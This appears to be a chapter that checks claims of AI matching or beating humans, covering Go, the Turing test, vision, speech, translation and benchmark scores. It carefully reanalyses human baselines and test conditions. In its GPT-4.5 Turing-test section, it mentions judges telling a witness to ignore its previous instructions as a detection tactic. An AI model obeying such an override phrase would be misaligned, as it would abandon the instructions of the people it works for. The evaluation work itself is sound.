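*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) reported a weakness that none of these matches had exposed. The researchers trained an opponent solely to defeat KataGo, a freely available Go program stronger than any human. The opponent didn't play Go well in general. It steered KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't defend the group until it was too late to save it.

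The attack still worked when KataGo was given more time to think and searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this defence helped but could still be beaten. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions per move. According to the paper, people find the positions these attacks produce easy to handle correctly.

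One could argue that KataGo's weakness to a simple trap refutes the claim of superhuman Go. A champion who kept falling into the same trap would not stay champion, and a strong player who knows this one can now beat the machine. The counterargument is that "better" in games has always meant getting better results against opponents who are trying to play well. Beating KataGo doesn't make the attacker a better player, because the attacker may still lose to players whom KataGo beats.

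The second argument is stronger for scoring what people announced in 2016, because nobody then knew of the attack and AlphaGo would very probably have won a normal match against anyone alive. If the headline is read more broadly to mean that no person could ever beat such a program, the claim was premature and remained so in 2024. AlphaGo never faced the attack because DeepMind had retired it, but the attack worked against several other programs, which suggests that the weakness was common.

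The finding also shows that the arithmetic above applies only to the kind of opponent in the sample. Sixty straight wins over professionals playing professional Go are overwhelming evidence of how a system will do against similar opponents, but no evidence of how it will do against someone who plays strangely on purpose. Anyone who relies on a system to withstand determined attackers therefore has to test it against them.

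### The pass mark that Turing didn't set

The judges in a Turing test act as the machine's opponents, so its score depends on their skill as well as its own. The pass mark has caused as much confusion as the judges.

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a party game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from another room, the man pretends to be the woman, and an interrogator has to work out who is who. Turing then imagined a machine taking the man's part. His criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in the original game.

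Elsewhere in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Later organisers used the remaining 30% as a pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), which adapts the game to imitations of particular people, notes that the figure comes from a separate prediction, not from the criterion for passing. Turing's later remarks support this. In 1952 he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed, which would contradict his forecast if fooling 30% of judges were enough.

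The first of the three announcements about conversation concerned ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Weizenbaum (1966) explains that it looked for a keyword, cut the sentence into parts and put them back into a stock phrase, so that "It seems that you hate me" could become "What makes you think I hate you". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats.

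Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, and he called this "a striking form of Turing's test". *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes the passage, in which Weizenbaum goes on to ask what experiment would make the test rigorous. He wanted to reduce people's awe of the program, so the broad claim that ELIZA passed as human comes from later publicity. For example, the *eliza manual* for a home-computer version says that ELIZA soon became famous for making people think they were talking to a person.

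### Ten judges out of thirty

On 8 June 2014, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* announced that a program had passed the Turing test "for the very first time". The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. Like ELIZA's therapist, the character provided an excuse for the program's failings. Vladimir Veselov, one of its developers, said the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything.

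Each judge had five minutes to chat with a machine and a person at the same time. The university reported that Goostman convinced 33% of 30 judges, which matches the count of 10 in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. For 10 out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 19% to 51%. (The 38% to 96% for five games comes from the same formula.) Goostman's true success rate could therefore have been well below the 30% mark or roughly at chance.

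The rule required more than 30%, so if one fewer judge had been fooled, Goostman would have scored exactly 30% and failed. According to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a blog about the event, the program had convinced 25% of judges in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012. A program that had not improved since 2008 would still fool at least 10 of 30 judges about one time in five. Reading had also entered five programs and announced the best result, which made it more likely that one would pass by chance.

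A 30% mark is too low to show that people can't tell a program from a person. A judge who guesses is wrong half the time, and the Loebner Prize, a long-running chatbot competition, required a program to fool half the judges to win its silver medal. In a recent experiment, online workers mistook even ELIZA for the human in 27% of games against a real person.

### GPT-4.5 in a three-party test

That experiment produced the last of the eight announcements. In March 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed. The full journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), was published in May 2026.

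The two cognitive scientists recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

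A machine that judges can't tell from a person should win half of these contests. But judges who aren't paying attention would also pick the machine half the time, so the researchers included two weak controls, ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given minimal instructions. They also tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts each. One contained only some background facts and an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human. The other added the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human, including in a later round with a 15-minute limit.

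| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games (73%), with a 95% interval of about 67% to 78%. Goostman's interval was three times as wide. The researchers had chosen the persona by trying five prompts on seven models, which could have inflated the score, but they then tested the chosen persona on new people. The Reading organizers chose their winner and reported its score from the same event.

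A score of 73% is odd for a test of indistinguishability, because it means judges could tell the model and the person apart but usually took the model for the human. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and the model fitted their idea of a person better than real people did. Most judges made small talk, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The few who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions were the most accurate.

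The narrow claim included the persona, so the dependence on one doesn't invalidate it. GPT-4.5 had come out a month before the preprint, so the claim about that model is accurate. The title, however, referred to large language models in general. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, released eight months before the preprint, also passed by the researchers' standard, so a claim that *some* language model could pass would strictly count as late. Because of that earlier release, the crossing date for Goostman and ELIZA is a range from July 2024 to early 2025.

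### Whether people can tell in general

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* shows how the broad reading spread, because an ordinary reader would conclude from it that people can no longer tell AI from a person in conversation. The evidence on that claim is mixed.

The best contrary result is slightly older and comes from *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran both of Turing's games 37 times each, with no time limit. Judges identified the man who was imitating a woman 43% of the time, no better than guessing, but they spotted GPT-4-Turbo in 97% of games. The machine games averaged 14 minutes. Temtsin and colleagues attribute other researchers' results, which were more favourable to machines, to the five-minute limit in those studies.

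The 15-minute round weakens that explanation, since both language models passed it. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5's lower score could reflect the change of model as much as the extra time. LLaMa-3.1 is a better comparison because it was tested in both rounds, and its fall from 65% to 56% among online workers is small enough to be chance. Prompting probably explains more of the disagreement. GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to use formal language and answer in up to two sentences, which is close to how people expect a machine to write.

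In an independent replication in May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players got and had it write its own role instead of writing one for it. The games were in Finnish, which makes up little of the text that models learn from, and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted that judges would do better than chance, but of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

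This extends the result to another language and a self-written prompt, but the sample is hardly larger than Goostman's. Setting aside the undecided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 67%. A pass here means only that the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from guessing, which is easier to achieve with few judges. The test also had no weak chatbot to show that the judges could spot one. Segersven and Henttonen found that judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and did worse than chance when they relied on language.

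Outside typed one-to-one chat, people can still usually tell models from humans. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions and found that participants only sometimes mistook the models for people. Settling the broad claim about GPT-4.5 or any of its successors would take a large test with expert judges, rewards for correct answers and conversations of several hours, and nobody has yet run one.

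## Checking claims of human parity in vision, speech, translation and reading

Claims that a program "matches humans" at labelling photographs or translating news usually rest on a comparison with a human baseline, rather than a direct contest like those Garry Kasparov and Lee Sedol played against machines. Few people dispute the machine's score. The human score is less certain because it depends on who the people were, their pay and instructions, how long they spent, and how the scorers handled disagreements.

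Six announcements between 2015 and 2021 relied on such a baseline. In each case the machine equalled or narrowly beat the human figure on the test, so all six are accurate on the narrow reading, but they are much less accurate on the broad readings.

| Announcement | Machine | People | Source of the human figure | Broad reading | Verdict on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, February 2015 | 4.94% errors | 5.1% errors | One trained annotator | Recognises objects better than people | Premature, −5 to −7 years |
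| Conversational speech, October 2016 | 5.8% and 11.0% errors | 5.9% and 11.3% errors | A commercial transcription service | Transcribes conversation as well as people can | Premature, no full crossing date |
| CheXNet on chest X-rays, November 2017 | 0.435 | 0.387 | Average of four radiologists | Reads chest X-rays better than radiologists | Premature, no crossing date |
| SQuAD reading test, January 2018 | 82.44% | 82.304% | Online workers on $9 an hour | Reads better than people | Premature, no crossing date |
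| Chinese–English news, March 2018 | 69.0 out of 100 | 68.5 out of 100 | Hired translators, rated by crowd workers | Translates as well as professionals | Premature by more than two years |
| SuperGLUE language tests, January 2021 | 90.3 | 89.8 | Mostly online workers, often on 100 questions per task | Understands language better than people | Unresolved |

### One person and 1,500 photographs

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, from breeds of terrier to letter openers. In the yearly contest based on it, a program could name five categories for each image and was wrong only if none of them matched the official label. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, compared with a human error rate of 5.1%.

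The 5.1% error rate came from one person. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), this annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute, choosing from a list with 13 example pictures for each category. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% wrong, often because they didn't notice that the right category was an option. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, they were both wrong 2.4% of the time. The human error rate could therefore have been set at 2.4%, 5.1% or 12.0%. The winning program of 2014 had an error rate of 6.7%, which was already better than the 12.0% figure.

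The machine's lead of 0.16 percentage points amounts to fewer than three images in 1,500. The 95% interval around the annotator's error rate runs from about 4.1% to 6.3%, so the result could not show which was better. The program's developers denied that their result meant "machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general".

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, built a much stronger human baseline. About a fifth of the photographs show things from more than one category, such as a desk with a screen and a mouse, so they accepted any correct label. Five of the researchers then trained for the test. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, consulted a dog-show judge about difficult breeds, and labelled 2,000 images each over 28 days. All five did better than the models of early 2015, by 3% to 9%. The best reached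 97.3%, against 95.5% for the best model of 2020, a gap small enough to count as a tie.

Shankar and colleagues also tested the models and people on a second set of photographs, which some of the researchers had earlier helped collect by nearly the same method as the first. The models' accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, while no person's changed by more than one point. The models had partly learned the peculiarities of the first set.

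By 2022 models had taken the overall lead. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) corrected the labels again and compared newer models with the best of the five people. The top model scored 98.6% and the person 97.4%, although the person was still slightly ahead on inanimate objects, 99.0% to 98.8%. More than a third of the model's remaining mistakes would be obvious to anyone familiar with the categories. I therefore date the crossing to between 2020 and 2022, but only for photographs of this kind and in comparison with people who know the categories. If models have matched human vision in general, they did so later.

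Better labels keep changing these scores. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 test photographs that also appeared in the training data, each with a different label there. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues reported that about 12% of the original labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. AI models now help people correct the labels. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators re-examined images on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, disagreed with their label. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

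### How hard the transcribers tried

In October 2016 Microsoft researchers announced human parity in transcribing telephone conversations. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) used two sets of calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

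To measure the human error rate, Microsoft researchers added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a transcription company that Microsoft already used. One transcriber typed out each recording and a second corrected the result, and neither received any special instructions. The 4% human error rate that researchers had long cited came only from a "personal communication".

IBM's speech researchers thought Microsoft's 5.9% looked high and commissioned their own measurement. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had a transcription company choose people with good records and teach them the conventions behind the official transcripts. Three transcribers each spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of speech, and a fourth checked their work. The results, as word error rates, show how much the human level depends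 on effort:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's best transcriber after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |

IBM's system was more accurate than Microsoft's, but Saon and colleagues denied that it had reached parity. They thought parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. They also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the systems' training data.

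Two members of the Microsoft team replied in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) that they had meant to measure ordinary professional work, not the best that people could do. IBM could have lowered its human error rate further by hiring more transcribers or letting them confer, so somebody has to decide how much human effort to allow. IBM had also picked its best transcriber by their score on the test itself, and its transcribers could hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's heard separate snippets. As for the overlap in speakers, the four new voices were harder for the machine, but harder for people by almost the same amount.

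Stolcke and Droppo ran an informal test at a speech conference, where attendees saw a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance and guessed which was which. Attendees were right in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly better than chance. The machine's one distinctive weakness was confusing "uh", which a speaker uses to keep the floor, with "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on.

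This defence works for Switchboard, where the machine beat one of IBM's three transcribers before their transcripts were checked. On CallHome, the weakest of the three beat the machine by more than two percentage points. Hearing the whole call probably helped the transcribers, but people listening to a conversation normally hear all of it, so the broad claim was premature. In August 2017, ten months after the announcement, Microsoft reported a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber. There is no equally clear date for when machines reached parity on CallHome.

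Ordinary transcription software can still make more errors than careful people. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a machine error rate of 5.14% on American radio, while two people who transcribed the same clips differed on 2.57% of words. The compilers call this gap modest. It is weak evidence about the best systems, because they tested the software they had used to build the collection.

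### Four radiologists and no answer key

In November 2017, researchers at Stanford University presented CheXNet, a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The paper's title described its detection as "radiologist-level", and Andrew Ng, one of its developers, wrote on Twitter that it diagnosed pneumonia better than radiologists.

An X-ray alone often can't establish whether a patient has pneumonia, so the researchers testing CheXNet had no independent answers to score it against. They asked four Stanford radiologists to label 420 images, then compared CheXNet's labels with theirs and each radiologist's labels with those of the other three. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive calls that were right and equals 1 for a perfect match. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. One radiologist scored 0.442, so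 CheXNet beat the group's average but not its best member. The low scores also show that the radiologists often disagreed with one another.

The human readers saw only the frontal view and no patient history, which is less than they would have in a hospital, and the researchers listed both restrictions as limitations. The comparison also covered a single disease, while a radiologist reading a chest X-ray has to notice anything that might be wrong.

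In 2018 a group led by John Zech tested networks of this type on X-rays from hospitals that hadn't supplied their training images. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on these than on X-rays from the hospitals where they were trained. They could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, which may have helped them predict the diagnosis, because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others. Radiologists who change jobs don't usually lose accuracy for this reason. I score the broad claim as premature, and no later test of the whole job gives a date for crossing the threshold.

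### Workers on $3.60 an hour

As noted earlier, the human baseline in the SQuAD announcement of January 2018 understated human ability because the scorers counted two sensible answers in different words as a mistake. For the next version of the test, SQuAD 2.0, the makers took a majority vote among several workers and allowed a minute per question instead of 24 seconds. They also added questions that the passage doesn't answer, on which a program had to abstain. By 2023 the best specialised systems outscored people by 8.3 percentage points on the old test and 4.1 on the new one, according to Declerck and colleagues.

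The broad claim that programs read better than people was premature. These leads came too late to support it, and the test measured too little. In 2017 the computer scientists Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added one distracting sentence to each SQuAD passage. The sentence did not change the right answer and seldom misled people, but it lowered the average score of 16 published programs from 75% to 36%. Programs misled so easily were not reading better than people a few months later.

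SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tests, was meant to be harder to beat than its predecessor, GLUE. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, scoring 90.3 against a human baseline of 89.8.

The human score of 89.8 is an average of figures that different groups obtained in different ways. For a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the researchers averaged people's individual scores, but for most of the other tests they took a majority vote. Declerck and colleagues found that pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, with the lowest rate on a reading test where machines later outscored people. On another reading test, with no published pay rate, people got 18.2% of the yes-or-no judgements wrong, which suggests that some of them weren't trying very hard.

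Some human scores rest on only 100 questions, including the 89% for yes-or-no questions about a passage. If those questions are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval is about 81% to 94%. The five best systems of 2023 scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, all within that interval. A half-point lead over such a baseline is too small to show that a system outperforms people.

Some official answers were also wrong. One question was whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is "true", even though shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo according to the accompanying passage. A careful reader loses a mark on this question, but a program trained on thousands of similar questions may pick up accidental patterns that lead it to the official answer.

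A bad baseline can't show that people were better, either. In 2023 people still led on some other language tests, such as math word problems, by 87% to 54.2%. But those tests measured different skills, so I score the broad claim for SuperGLUE as unresolved.

### Microsoft's definition of parity in translation

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Of the six claims, this one had the most carefully designed evaluation and later received the most thorough re-examination.

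*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines parity intuitively as a bilingual person judging a machine's translation to be equivalent to a human one. For the test, it uses a statistical definition, under which a machine achieves parity if its quality scores do not differ significantly from those of human translations of the same texts.

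As in the Finnish Turing test, failing to find a difference counts as a pass, even if the test wasn't sensitive enough to detect one. Careless raters therefore make parity easier to reach.

The researchers took their texts from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main yearly contest. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, in random order. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch workers who weren't paying attention, repeated the exercise on different samples, and collected at least 1,827 ratings for each set of translations.

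Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5, a statistical tie. The best system from the 2017 contest scored 62.3 and Google's public service 54.1, so the improvement over other translation systems was large.

The human score again depended on who did the translation. WMT already had a human translation of these texts, but Hassan and colleagues knew that it contained errors and paid for a new one, with instructions to translate from scratch. The old translation scored only 62.1. If they had used it as the baseline, they could have announced that their system was significantly better than people. They also stated that their result did not necessarily apply to other languages or kinds of text.

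### What changed when professionals read whole articles

Microsoft released its translations and ratings, and within months two groups used them to repeat the comparison. Each group changed parts of the design that it suspected had hidden the machine's mistakes.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the test set had originally been written in English. WMT's organisers had translated them into Chinese for the contest, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. The sentences originally written in Chinese had a vocabulary about 13% more varied than those translated from English.

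The group asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human translation and the machine translations from Microsoft and Google. The raters saw the sentences in their original order, with the surrounding Chinese text. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's. On texts originally written in English, Microsoft's was slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

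The same pattern appeared in the ratings Microsoft had collected from crowd workers. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed the ratings, the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on sentences originally written in Chinese, and the lead disappeared on the rest. Averaging the two halves of the test had concealed this difference.

The raters' expertise also mattered. On the original Chinese texts, the professionals rated the human translation clearly better than the machine translation, while the three researchers saw no significant difference. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13 for the researchers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even 0.25 is low, so good translations are hard to judge even for professionals.

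In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested how context affects judgments of translation quality. They recruited professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Some judged which translation conveyed the Chinese original more accurately, while others saw only the English and judged which was better written. All of them rated both single sentences and whole articles.

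| Change in the design | Original or weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Source text (ranking score) | Started in English: human 0.77, machine 1.06, no significant difference | Started in Chinese: human 1.94, machine 1.20, human better |
| Raters (ranking score) | Non-professionals: human 1.32, machine 0.94, no significant difference | Professionals: human 2.25, machine 1.20, human better |
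| Unit of text (share of raters' choices on accuracy) | Single sentences: human 41%, machine 50%, no significant difference | Whole articles: human 52%, machine 37%, human better |

Professionals who saw single sentences rated Microsoft's translation and the human one as equally accurate, as Microsoft had found. They rated the human translation as more accurate only when they read complete articles. They preferred the quality of the English in the human version in both cases, by 51% to 32% on sentences and by about 50% to 22% on articles.

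In one example, a Chinese article mentioned a Hong Kong festival in two consecutive sentences. Microsoft's system translated its name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first and "Python Cultural Festival" in the second. A reader who sees both sentences can tell that something is wrong, but one who sees only the second, without the Chinese, has no reason to suspect an error. The system translated each sentence separately and had no way to keep names consistent, so rating sentences separately hid the errors it was most likely to make.

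The two groups later combined their work. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) had a bilingual researcher look for errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. The researcher found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and in 81 of those from Microsoft's human translation. A second human translation, which another agency had edited heavily to make the English flow, had errors in 103. Professionals much preferred the English of this second translation to the machine's, but they did not significantly prefer its accuracy, even when judging whole articles. These results would not have refuted a claim that the machine matched that agency in accuracy alone.

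These studies were small. Five people did the rankings, four worked in each condition of the experiment on context, and one counted the errors. But their results agree, and a much larger trial supported them. At WMT in 2018, a system beat the human translation from English into Czech under the old rules. In 2019 the organisers switched to original source texts and gave raters the surrounding document, and the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system.

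### The defence that everyone used the same rules

Microsoft's researchers could fairly reply that they had claimed parity only under their field's accepted procedure. They used WMT's rating software and a source-based method from another established contest, added their own safeguards, and published the data that let others find the problems. Läubli and colleagues praised them for this and stressed that a different result under different rules didn't mean either group had made a mistake. The other announcements have similar defences, since the ImageNet and SQuAD teams took their human figures from the people who ran the tests.

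The defence is a good reason to score the narrow reading as accurate, but not the broad one, because WMT's organisers had designed the accepted procedure to rank machines against one another. Wrongly rating two machines as equal does little harm, and leaving out the context is fair to both because both translate sentence by sentence. The studies that had found crowd workers good enough as raters also used older systems, whose mistakes were easier to spot. As machines improved, the procedure became less able to distinguish their translations from people's, and under Microsoft's definition that loss of sensitivity counted as progress towards parity.

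Microsoft's summary also left out the qualification. It described the translations as "at human parity when compared to professional human translations", and most readers would not guess that this meant crowd workers had rated the two as equal when judging single sentences.

Later comparisons indicate that machine translation of Chinese–English news did not reach human parity until after 2020. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators with access to whole documents marked the errors in translations by leading 2020 systems, including Chinese–English ones, and clearly preferred the human versions. The date probably differs between languages. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined claims from the 2019 contest for three language pairs and rejected all except parity from English into German.

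## Checking claims that rest on benchmark and exam scores

In claims of human parity, the human score was usually the doubtful one. When a company announces a large language model's test score, that score needs just as much checking. The software around a model can change its score greatly, as it did for Astra, and a developer may own the questions its model is tested on.

Four checks, made in this order, catch most of the problems:

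1. Who ran the test, and who turned the marks into the published figure?
2. Had the model met the questions, or close copies of them, in training?
3. How much computing did the model have, and what software?
4. What does a high score predict outside the test?

The narrow reading should include who ran the test and what training data, computing power and software were used, because the result depends on all of them. Whether the broad reading holds depends mainly on how well the score predicts performance outside the test. All four announcements below are accurate on the narrow reading once their conditions are stated.

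| Announcement | Reported result | Broad reading | Verdict on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on the bar exam, March 2023 | 298 out of 400, "around the top 10%" | Better at law than nine in ten would-be lawyers | Premature, no crossing date |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing | Works out unfamiliar puzzles as well as people | Premature, by up to 20 months |
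| o3 on FrontierMath, December 2024 | Over 25% | A model people can use solves a quarter of very hard maths problems | Premature, −1 to −11 months |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | 99.9% with an adapter | Learns unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people | Unresolved |

### Who ran the test

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, is half multiple choice and half essays. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and the most common pass mark is 270.

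Researchers from the legal-software company Casetext and from Stanford University gave GPT-4 the bar exam, but OpenAI published the percentile ranking without a source. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked the references in OpenAI's technical report and found none about the bar exam. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The ranking probably came from an unofficial conversion chart for Illinois, on which 300 points was at the 90th percentile in February 2019.

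February is an odd month to choose, because most people who sit the exam then have already failed it in July. In February 2021 Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
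| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 45th percentile is easy to check. Martínez estimates that 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4. Of the 69% who pass, the share below GPT-4 is therefore 31 out of 69, or 45%. (His abstract gives 48%.)

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first calculated GPT-4's percentile rejected his conclusion. His figures for first-time candidates rest on assumptions, including that scores follow a bell curve. But the July figure comes straight from a published chart, and it is already far from the top 10%.

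The essay marks are less certain than the multiple-choice marks, which Martínez reproduced. The graders were lawyers, but they had no official marking guide and no reported training in grading bar exams. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose marks are unpublished. This uncertainty is unlikely to change the finding that GPT-4 passed. It had 158 points from multiple choice, so it needed only 112 from the essays to pass, 28 fewer than it received. Only about 4% of first-time candidates score below 112 on the essays.

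It is therefore accurate to say that the model passed with a score near the top 10% of a February group, but premature to say that it reached the top 10% of all candidates. Later models may well have done so, but establishing when would require essays marked under the official rules.

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. In December 2024 OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in a livestream that the company's new o3 model could get "over 25%", while everything on the market got less than 2%. OpenAI had run the test itself. Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after the model's release. In that test o3 scored about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure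 that matched Epoch's, but Chen quoted the higher one, and the press repeated it.

Published scores can also change after an announcement. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% by the next day. The score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few points between runs and that it had made corrections. Some of the changes favoured its rival. But two Stanford researchers told Forlini that developers can rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Anyone scoring an announcement should save a dated copy of the figures.

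### Whether the model had seen the questions

A model that trained on a benchmark's questions may remember the answers, a problem known as contamination. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a subtler version, in which developers choose training examples that closely resemble the test. The score then rises for much the same reason, even though no question has leaked.

A month after the o3 demonstration, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the solutions to all but 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally.

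Branford and Kraft think such a deal undermines the conditions for trustworthy testing. It certainly means outsiders can't confirm the December score. But access to the answers isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, and a model that had memorised most of the solutions would presumably have scored far above 25%.

ARC Prize keeps some questions in its ARC-AGI benchmarks hidden to guard against leaks. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports record scores only on hidden puzzles. It tested o3 on 100 of them.

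OpenAI had, however, trained o3 on 75% of the puzzles in the public training set. Those puzzles are meant for training and the test puzzles were different, so this wasn't contamination. But o3 had practised the format, which weakens any claim about unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize said in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that it had not yet tested a version without this practice, so it couldn't tell how much the practice had helped.

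Martínez also points out that a model trained on a vast amount of text, including legal text, is in effect taking an open-book version of an exam that people sit without books, even if it has never seen the questions.

### How much computing the model had

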